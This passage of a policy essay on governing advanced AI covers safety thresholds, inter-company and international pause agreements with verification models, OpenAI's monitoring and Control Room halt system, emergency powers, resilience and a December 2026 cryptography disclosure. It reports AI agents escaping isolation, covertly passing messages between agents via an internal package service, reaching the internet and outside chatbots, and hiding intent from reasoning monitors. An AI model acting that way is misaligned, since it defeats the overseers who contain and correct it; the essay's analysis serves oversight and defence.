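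Supporters of publication duties reply that lawmakers can learn something even from weak thresholds. Anyone can now read that OpenAI has no settled tiers for most loss-of-control risks, and can ask why. Critics can also use old versions to show exactly what a company has changed. The filing commits OpenAI to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. If OpenAI published those conditions, outsiders could check whether any had occurred.

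This is a fair reply, but the information is useful only if somebody acts on it. Lehane admits that the leading companies "largely set their own rules", and OpenAI now wants Congress to pass mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. Because of the recent jump in abilities, it has also endorsed some state bills it did not support before. A legislature could start with cyberattacks, which are easier to test for than help with weapons, and keep enforcing the companies' own thresholds for weapons. Before approving any framework, a regulator could ask the company to describe a realistic test result that would make it stop, because a threshold probably does nothing if the company can't describe one.

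### Promises that companies make together

Many people inside the companies want a shared arrangement. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want governments and companies to be able to slow down later, but they do not ask for a pause. They say that competition deters any company or country from slowing down alone. The letter is not binding, but each company now knows that senior people at its competitors share this concern. In the payoff table, this could raise A's confidence that B would pause.

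Two months later, six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Amodei, the accord encouraged embedded evaluators across the industry. Such evaluators could make later promises easier to check, though the accord does little to enforce them.

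In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* explains that the limits would rise as confidence in safety and people's own abilities grew. If all competitors had to meet the same condition, a company would no longer fall behind by obeying it. The proposal leaves open who reviews the evidence and who can order a pause. Unless the companies agree on both, each could decide for itself that it had passed.

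Competitors that agree to slow down may also break competition law, which is meant to stop them from jointly restricting supply. Amodei accepts that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. In his November essay, he proposed legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors. A legal speed limit would bind every company at once, so they would not have to negotiate one themselves.

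### Agreements between countries

A company bound by a national law may still worry about foreign competitors. Otto (2024), in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, suggests that countries including the United States and China agree now to halt potentially unsafe training once AI comes too close to escaping human control. Public AI safety institutes would decide what counts as too close. Like the companies' if-then commitments, the treaty could appeal even to people who doubt the danger. A reader objected that the proposal leaves its most important detail for later, and Otto replied that it only outlines a solution.

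The threshold would be hardest to negotiate when one country was about to reach it. Otto suggests that a laboratory could continue if it showed that its risk of losing control was below 0.002 percent a year, which he gives as the accepted level for nuclear reactors. Showing this from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 150,000 years of operation without an accident. Reactor engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves. AI developers have no comparable figures, so the institutes would have to judge a laboratory's argument that its risk was low enough.

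Countries also need to know that the others are complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system and that states have notoriously violated it. AI development is easier to inspect in one respect, because it needs large numbers of specialised chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines chip tracking, inspections and export controls for agreements that cover all computing power above a threshold. It does not consider whether consumer chips could be used to cheat, or whether governments would accept the inspections.

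*Agreements Have a Clock*, the model in which a leading country can pause alone for about 12 months, also asks how long two countries would keep an agreement to pause. Each scores 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances scores 3.2 if the other does not respond in time, and 1.0 if the other finds out and restarts. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating pays no better than complying when

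1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) = 2.5,

which gives p ≈ 0.32. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every cheat. At this level a secret programme would still succeed about two times in three, but the risk of being caught would be enough to deter a country that had these scores.

The agreement weakens because computing power keeps growing during the pause. At the start, a follower that cheats needs 12 months to overtake the paused leader. After two years it needs less than six, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. Inspectors have to find a secret programme faster, so inspection costs more. After about 19 months it costs more than the countries gain by not racing, so they would refuse to renew the agreement.

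| Change to the model | Last month in which both countries would still agree |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| A country needs two months to respond to cheating | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

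These dates depend on scores and inspection costs that Gan chose for illustration. The model also treats a temporary lead as valuable in itself. If only reaching the final stage first mattered, cheating would not be worthwhile here, because the leader would restart and still finish first. When Gan uses the 75 percent chance of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project's scenario, the leader at first prefers waiting to restarting a deadly race, so its threat to respond is not credible. An agreement then holds only from about month 6 to month 10. The warning about growing computing power is more reliable than any of the dates, and it means a treaty should tighten its inspections over time.

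Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project propose a more drastic remedy in their plan for a slowdown agreed between the United States and China, which is that countries should be able to destroy the data centers built since the deal. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo warns that if such a deal collapsed, the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Each country might hold a switch that disables the other's new data centers, or they might build in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a war. This could keep the time to respond from shrinking, if governments found the cheating early and dared to use the switches. Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of anything like their plan happening at 5 to 20 percent.

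A country that gets far ahead in AI may also have to promise not to use it to destroy its rivals, who might otherwise attack first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the United States could make such a promise believable. One method, which political scientists call "tying hands", is to make the promise so publicly that breaking it would damage the government's reputation. This is weak protection against a country that AI has made overwhelmingly powerful, because it could gain much more from breaking the promise than it would lose in reputation. The leaders who made the promise may also change their minds or lose office.

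Patell and Guest think "foreclosure guarantees" could be stronger. These are steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the country to destroy its rivals even if it later wanted to, though some depend on technology that does not exist yet. A promise could also help prevent an attack without fully convincing rivals. They are unsure whether AI can give one country such power, whether the United States will get it and how the United States would use it, so a modest increase in their confidence might be enough.

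## Preparing for changes that no trigger names

People who write a treaty or a company framework can set triggers only for dangers they have imagined. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 by a route that no published threshold described. They wrote files to OpenAI's internal service for storing software packages, which let them pass messages between agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. They also reached the internet through that service. The first thing people noticed seems to have been an ordinary computer fault. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that the service became unstable and stopped on July 4, and that OpenAI began to treat the matter as a security incident the next day.

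A company or government can still prepare for accidents it has not thought of, because many of them call for the same responses. Somebody has to notice the problem and stop it, and somebody needs a plan and the authority to carry it out. Hospitals, banks and other services have to keep running in the meantime.

### Noticing what nobody listed

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped limiting its monitoring to the work it considered riskiest. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes the system OpenAI introduced in August, which covers all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use software tools. Classifiers send anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can page staff. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring requires about a fifth more computing, but outsiders can't calculate what that costs because the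 company hasn't said how much of its computing the system covers.

Broad monitoring produces many false alarms. Suppose a company checks a million sessions, ten of which are dangerous, and its monitor catches nine of those but also flags one in a thousand harmless sessions. Staff would receive about 1,009 alerts, fewer than 1 percent of them real. If an automated investigator then dismissed 95 percent of the false alarms and one of the real ones, staff would have a manageable 58 alerts to read, eight of them real, but the company would have missed two of the ten dangerous sessions. The analysts Wohlstetter studied had similar trouble telling real warnings from irrelevant information before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

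A monitor that reads a model's reasoning also depends on the model writing down what it intends, and OpenAI has found that such monitoring can lead a model to hide its intent. It is safer to watch the effects of the model's actions too, such as network traffic, spending and services that fail for no clear reason.

Companies can learn from each other's safety incidents only if they report them. OpenAI disclosed six incidents in September, when it introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Under its disclosure policy, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if people disagree, a group of senior safety staff decides. Lehane wants the law to go further and make companies promptly notify any organisation whose security their models have breached.

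A legal duty to report incidents has to define an incident, and the definition can cover only what somebody imagined in advance. Aviation has a way around this. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics about anything that struck them as unsafe, whether or not it caused harm. People who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The programme has received more than two million reports. An AI version would cost little compared with monitoring, though companies would worry about revealing trade secrets, and somebody would have to read all the reports.

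### Stopping within seconds

OpenAI's halt system, Control Room, tracks every research job that runs a model. When a monitor or a person decides to stop a job, the system marks the job as ended. The model produces output only when OpenAI's computers process a request from the job. Each request needs permission, so the computers refuse the job's next one. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives 35 seconds as the longest delay between the decision and the halt. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay, which occurs because the computers briefly store earlier permissions.

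The halt works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into a program. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, frontier research jobs lose their permission to run. This is the right default for an unexpected failure, but even if the system worked 99.9 percent of the time, research would stop for almost nine hours a year.

An incident on September 20 suggests that people take much longer to decide to stop a job than the machinery takes to stop it. An agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job kept running for about two and a half hours before staff stopped it. If people took that long to decide next time, a 35-second switch would hardly shorten the incident.

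The difference matters more when many agents work together. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. That many agents would do 25,000 hours of work in two and a half hours, but only about 97 hours of work in 35 seconds.

OpenAI now stops a job automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. That is a good trigger, but it covers only that event. For anything else, the person on duty must be willing to interrupt expensive work on a suspicion. Toyota lets any worker on its assembly lines call for a stop, and an AI company could encourage the same willingness by promising not to punish staff for mistaken stops.

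Even with faster decisions, a halt also can't stop copies of a model on other people's computers or undo what agents have already done. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements for emergencies.

OpenAI also tries to limit how much a model can reach before people know how it behaves. Its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, divides a model's life into three stages. A safety review examines both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage.

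| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems for training and testing | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems | The model's own good conduct, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever customers connect it to | Good conduct, classifiers and investigation of misuse afterwards |

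OpenAI isolates a model at first because it does not think it can yet count on training alone to prevent harm. It considers the risk to change greatly when staff start using the model, so a surprise during research should do less damage than the same surprise after that point. But the July and September incidents both happened during research, when isolation was supposed to be strongest. OpenAI now has teams of its best models continually try to break out, which should find some of the remaining gaps in the isolation.

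*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as organised arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They also help with unforeseen changes, because their writers have to state what they are assuming. OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, but in September the agent got out through the system that translates website names into network addresses. Any route out would have shown the assumption to be false, so nobody needed to foresee the one the agent found.

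A safety case cannot protect against the failure of an assumption that nobody wrote down. OpenAI, which is still working towards full safety cases, says new complexity appears at each level of ability. Its first guidelines also cover how staff run training and investigate model misconduct.

### Plans and powers for a crisis

Stopping a system gives people time, but perhaps not enough to design a new policy. In April 2008, two US Treasury officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote a memo known as "Break the Glass" about what to do if the banking system began to fail. Congress did not want a bank rescue at the time. After Lehman Brothers collapsed that September, the Treasury drew on the memo for a $700 billion rescue, which became law on October 3. The memo mainly proposed buying bad mortgage assets, but it was much more useful because it also listed buying shares in banks, which the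 Treasury switched to within two weeks.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposes similar preparation for relations between countries in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*. He considers it unrealistic to ask governments to stop competing for military advantage in AI now. But no government can be sure how fast AI will advance, what weapons its rivals will develop, or how a war fought with AI would end. Drexler expects this uncertainty to last and thinks it could eventually make governments want a way out of the race. By then, AI might be able to design and build defensive systems, and ways to check agreements, within years or even months.

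Drexler wants work to begin now on how such systems could operate, on how countries might come to see their interests differently, and on unofficial talks between analysts in rival countries. This would cost little more than salaries and meetings, and no government would have to change its policy yet. The main weakness is that uncertainty might not lead governments to cooperate. Drexler warns that a country might attack first if a rival became confident of winning. His plan also relies on technology that does not exist yet, so the talks and the study of each country's interests are safer investments than any detailed design.

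Prepared plans can also help people pass bad laws quickly. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and many of its surveillance powers came from proposals that officials had made earlier. Governments should therefore publish and debate their emergency plans while things are calm, as far as secrecy allows. Lehane wrote in September that the window for AI policy was open "for now", and anybody who waits for such a window before drafting will spend part of the available time on the draft.

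Officials need legal powers as well as plans. An AI emergency law might let a named official order companies to keep their records, admit inspectors and stop running certain models. The law should define an emergency by the harm threatened, such as many deaths or the loss of essential services, because a list of causes would probably omit the cause of the next emergency.

Such powers can easily outlast the emergency. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later, because each president had renewed it. Under Britain's stricter Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. But these limits do little good if ministers can choose a less strict law. During Covid-19, the government relied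 instead on public health law and a new act under which Parliament had less control.

In 2004 the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed that each extension of an emergency should need a larger majority, rising from a simple majority to 60, 70 and then 80 percent. Under a similar rule for AI, an official could order a halt within hours, but a long halt would need wide agreement. A minority could then block the extension of a halt that was still necessary, so the law should also let officials propose permanent rules through the usual process while the halt lasts.

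### Resilience outside the companies

Companies and the governments that watch them will miss some changes. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that society's resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations change. If they are right, institutions have some time to prepare.

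The shipping company Maersk's recovery from a cyberattack shows that resilience can keep a business running but can also depend on luck. In June 2017, malware aimed at Ukraine spread to Maersk's network and disabled most of its computers. Staff took bookings by hand, and the chairman said the company handled about 80 percent of its usual volume while it reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. It could restore its directory of users and permissions only because a power cut had disconnected one server, in Ghana, before the attack. The company lost about $300 million. Manual procedures and an offline copy would have helped after almost any kind of failure, including one that nobody at Maersk had imagined.

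OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for similar work on computer security. It describes a "defender's window", a period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. It recommends that governments and companies use that time to address old problems such as insecure software, weak access controls and poor funding for maintenance and recovery. OpenAI sells the AI that defenders would use, so it has a commercial interest in part of this advice, but the problems exist regardless of who supplies the tools.

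Spare staff and equipment look like waste in every year without a disaster, so budget cuts tend to fall on them. Resilience also helps least when the harm is permanent or strikes everyone at once. Maersk could buy thousands of computers because most other companies' factories and offices were still working.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" a change in their encryption. The agency explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some systems now in use (reproduced in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026). That night, eight technology companies endorsed the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

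Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to publish and when. The head of Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, said that his company had also received a briefing. British officials confirmed the discovery.

The public learned much less. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods or the dates of discovery. They also did not say whether the weaknesses broke any encryption or only made it somewhat weaker than people had thought. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes the disclosure as messy and reports that rumours spread in the absence of details, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

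Withholding the attack methods was clearly sensible, but whether to withhold the names of the algorithms is a harder choice. Naming them would help attackers work out where to look, but it would also help defenders decide which systems to replace first. Cloudflare's head advised people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older cryptographic methods. The companies and the government could have agreed beforehand on a standard notice stating who should act, by when and in what order, without explaining the attack.

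Officials seemed to contradict themselves by calling for immediate action while a separate government statement denied any "immediate and widespread threat", which EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) quotes. Both messages can be right. Spies can copy encrypted data today and read it once they have a working attack, which the NSA says adversaries are already preparing to do. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the problem in a simple rule. Data is at risk if

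years it must stay secret + years needed to change the encryption > years until an attack works.

If a hospital needs five years to change its systems and its medical records must stay secret for 20 years, any attack that arrives within 25 years puts records at risk. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own change from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. Changing sooner protects more of the data that people have yet to send, but not data that somebody has already copied.

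The replacement existed because people had prepared for a different danger, quantum computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could quickly solve the problems that RSA and elliptic curves depend on. Nobody had built such a machine, but the US standards agency NIST began a public competition for alternatives in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. These "post-quantum" standards depend on different mathematics, so they are safe from any attack that works only on the older mathematics, whether it comes from a quantum computer or from an AI's discovery. NIST had prepared for the old problems becoming easy to solve, so its work helped largely regardless of the cause.

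This also involved some luck, because the weaknesses could have been in the new mathematics. Anthropic had recently published a finding, unrelated to the secret one, of theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, including ML-KEM, the main new standard for agreeing on secret keys. CyberScoop reports that the weaknesses are too small to justify abandoning the algorithms, and the NSA has announced no plan to drop ML-KEM. But in 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a late-stage candidate in NIST's competition, in about an hour on a single processor core.

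NIST allowed for such failures by choosing methods based on several kinds of mathematics. If two kinds each had a 10 percent chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1 percent. The chance is higher if the same improving AI systems are studying both. Operators can also use an old method and a new one together, so that an attacker has to break both. Organisations still need to be able to replace an algorithm quickly. The journalist Greg Otto treats this ability as the real measure of readiness in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

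This preparation was expensive, with the White House estimating in 2024 that changing the US government's civilian systems would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035. The standards were ready before people were using them, and the NSA's warning would have been much less urgent if they had already been in use.

People disagree about whether the companies should slow this research. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause it and to confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. There is a good case for a pause, because every new attack is a secret that somebody might steal, and organisations will need years to replace what it breaks. The companies reply that laboratories outside America do this research too, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate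 research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports Goldwasser. But both have unusually strong models, so weaker laboratories may be further behind. The best answer may differ for the old and new standards. The warning about the old mathematics has already gone out, and another attack on it would add danger without making the advice much clearer. Research on the new standards is more valuable because organisations are about to spend billions of dollars on them and can still change their plans. Meanwhile, both companies have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

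### Reviewing a surprise

To learn from a surprise, planners need a record of what they expected before it happened, because hindsight bias distorts people's memories of their expectations. They should record each important forecast with its date, its probability and the reasons for it. A forecast can be right by accident, and the recorded reasons help planners check whether it was. After a surprise, the reasons also show which other forecasts are now doubtful. For example, if officials thought two events unlikely because they believed AI could not do original mathematics, they should reconsider the second forecast when the first event happens.

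The review can then ask four questions.

| Question | What to change if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Had nobody involved imagined it? | Bring in people with other kinds of knowledge, and put more into general preparation |
| Had people imagined it but thought it unlikely? | Check their reasons, and every other forecast that rests on them |
| Had they taken it seriously but not measured it? | Add a test or an indicator |
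| Had they measured it but not acted? | Change the threshold, the deadline or the person in charge |

The remedies are easy to confuse. A ministry that ignored a clear measurement needs to find out who ignored it. A workshop on imagining the future would be less embarrassing, but it would not address that failure.

In the cryptography case, people had imagined the danger. Cryptographers have never had a proof that RSA is secure, and they test such methods by attacking them. But most organisations set their timetables for replacing these methods by when they expected a quantum computer. A 2024 draft from NIST would have allowed some use of the old methods until 2035. Organisations seem to have treated a mathematical attack before then as possible but unlikely, so most of the answer comes from the second question. Officials should look for other plans that assume a mathematical problem will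 stay hard.

The AI companies had also measured the ability, since they found the weaknesses by testing their models on cryptography. But OpenAI's cyber thresholds concern attacks on computer systems, and Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so neither company had published a level of mathematical ability that would require a warning. They had to work out with the government what to do.

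Outsiders cannot judge whether anybody acted too slowly, because the companies are withholding the exact dates. They say that they found the weaknesses "in recent months" and reported them "promptly". A reviewer with security clearance could compare the dates of discovery, report and public warning without publishing the method. Many organisations that depend on encryption had two years' notice that replacements were ready, and their delay belongs under the fourth question.

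If planners reviewed only the surprises, they would learn to lower their thresholds after every miss and never to raise them. So they should also examine false alarms, and ask what harm each one did and whether staff now take alarms less seriously.

Quiet periods need a review too, because a year without incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if the chance of an incident were 22 percent every month, there would be about a 5 percent chance of twelve months in a row without one. The monitors may also be missing incidents, which a team can check by secretly staging harmless ones. If the monitors catch only 12 of 20, a year without detected incidents is weak evidence that none occurred.

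Planners should also record which way each threshold moves, and why. Suppose a company changes nine thresholds and loosens eight of them. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the chance of loosening at least eight would be 2 percent. The company may have had good evidence each time, but a pattern like this is a reason to ask an outsider to check its reasoning. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month it had to meet that standard, and such a record would have shown that change alongside its other revisions.

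### What exercises have shown

Exercises are good at finding confusion about who is in charge. In 2019 the US exercise Crimson Contagion simulated an influenza outbreak that began in China, and agencies were unsure which of them should lead. Exercise Cygnus had shown in 2016 that Britain's plans would not cope with a severe influenza pandemic. A smaller British exercise that year, called Alice, involved a coronavirus and raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing. Governments had still not fixed many of these problems when Covid-19 arrived.

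Boston is a more encouraging case. The city's hospitals and emergency services had practised repeatedly for mass casualties before the marathon bombing in April 2013. Three people died at the scene, but every injured person who reached a hospital survived. The exercises don't fully explain this, because there were also medical tents at the finish line and several major hospitals nearby.

There is less evidence about AI. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reported in 2024 on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players run governments and AI companies. The organisers saw races between players make the situation less stable, and thought cooperation was important for avoiding catastrophe. These are their impressions of a game they designed, so they are more useful for raising questions than for forecasting. An exercise for AI companies could produce firmer results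 by measuring how long staff take to stop a job when the alarm matches nothing in their instructions.

### Can anyone fund or audit this?

Spending on general preparation is easier to defend if it buys a measurable response. Otherwise, a finance minister might object that it has no clear end and could justify any expense. Cities fund fire brigades for their response, without knowing which building will burn. Similarly, an inspector can time how long a company takes to notice a staged incident, identify it, stop the work and restore normal service.

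The budget does not need a list of causes either. Suppose a government expects surprises of all kinds to have a 5 percent yearly chance of causing $10 billion in damage, and a measure would reduce the damage by a fifth. The measure is worth up to

0.05 × $10 billion × 0.2 = $100 million a year.

The estimates will be rough, but they let the minister compare one measure with another.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, gives a related answer to people who find companies' early safety policies too vague. Mature risk management took decades in other industries, so he thinks the realistic alternative to a rough policy is usually no policy. He wants critics to ask how often a company revises its policy, and whether it lists its open questions and eventually resolves them. Governments could likewise set up institutes with skilled staff and few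 powers, then add or remove powers as the institutes prove themselves. Counting revisions isn't enough, though, because a company could loosen its policy each time, which is another reason to record which way the thresholds move.

Outsiders have begun to get the access they would need for such an audit. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would examine OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes and what the assessors may publish.

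### When the change is faster than the response

The other objection is that a fast enough change will be over before anyone responds. This has already happened with much simpler software. In January 2003, the Slammer computer worm doubled the number of machines it had infected every 8.5 seconds at first, and reached about 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Even a halt system as fast as OpenAI's, which takes 35 seconds, would have let the worm grow about 17-fold at that initial rate.

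But Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw six months earlier, and machines that had it were safe. Owners who had not installed it could do almost nothing in those ten minutes. So the objection is right about responses that begin after the change does, and it strengthens the case for work done beforehand, such as installing patches, making offline copies and setting systems to shut down by default.

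Most changes also include slower steps. An AI system may find a mathematical weakness in an afternoon, but an attacker still has to turn it into a working tool and collect data worth reading. Planners can use that time if they already know whom to call and what to replace, but they won't always have it. If somebody steals the weights of a dangerous model, an order to halt won't stop them from using the copy, so the protection against theft has to work the first time.
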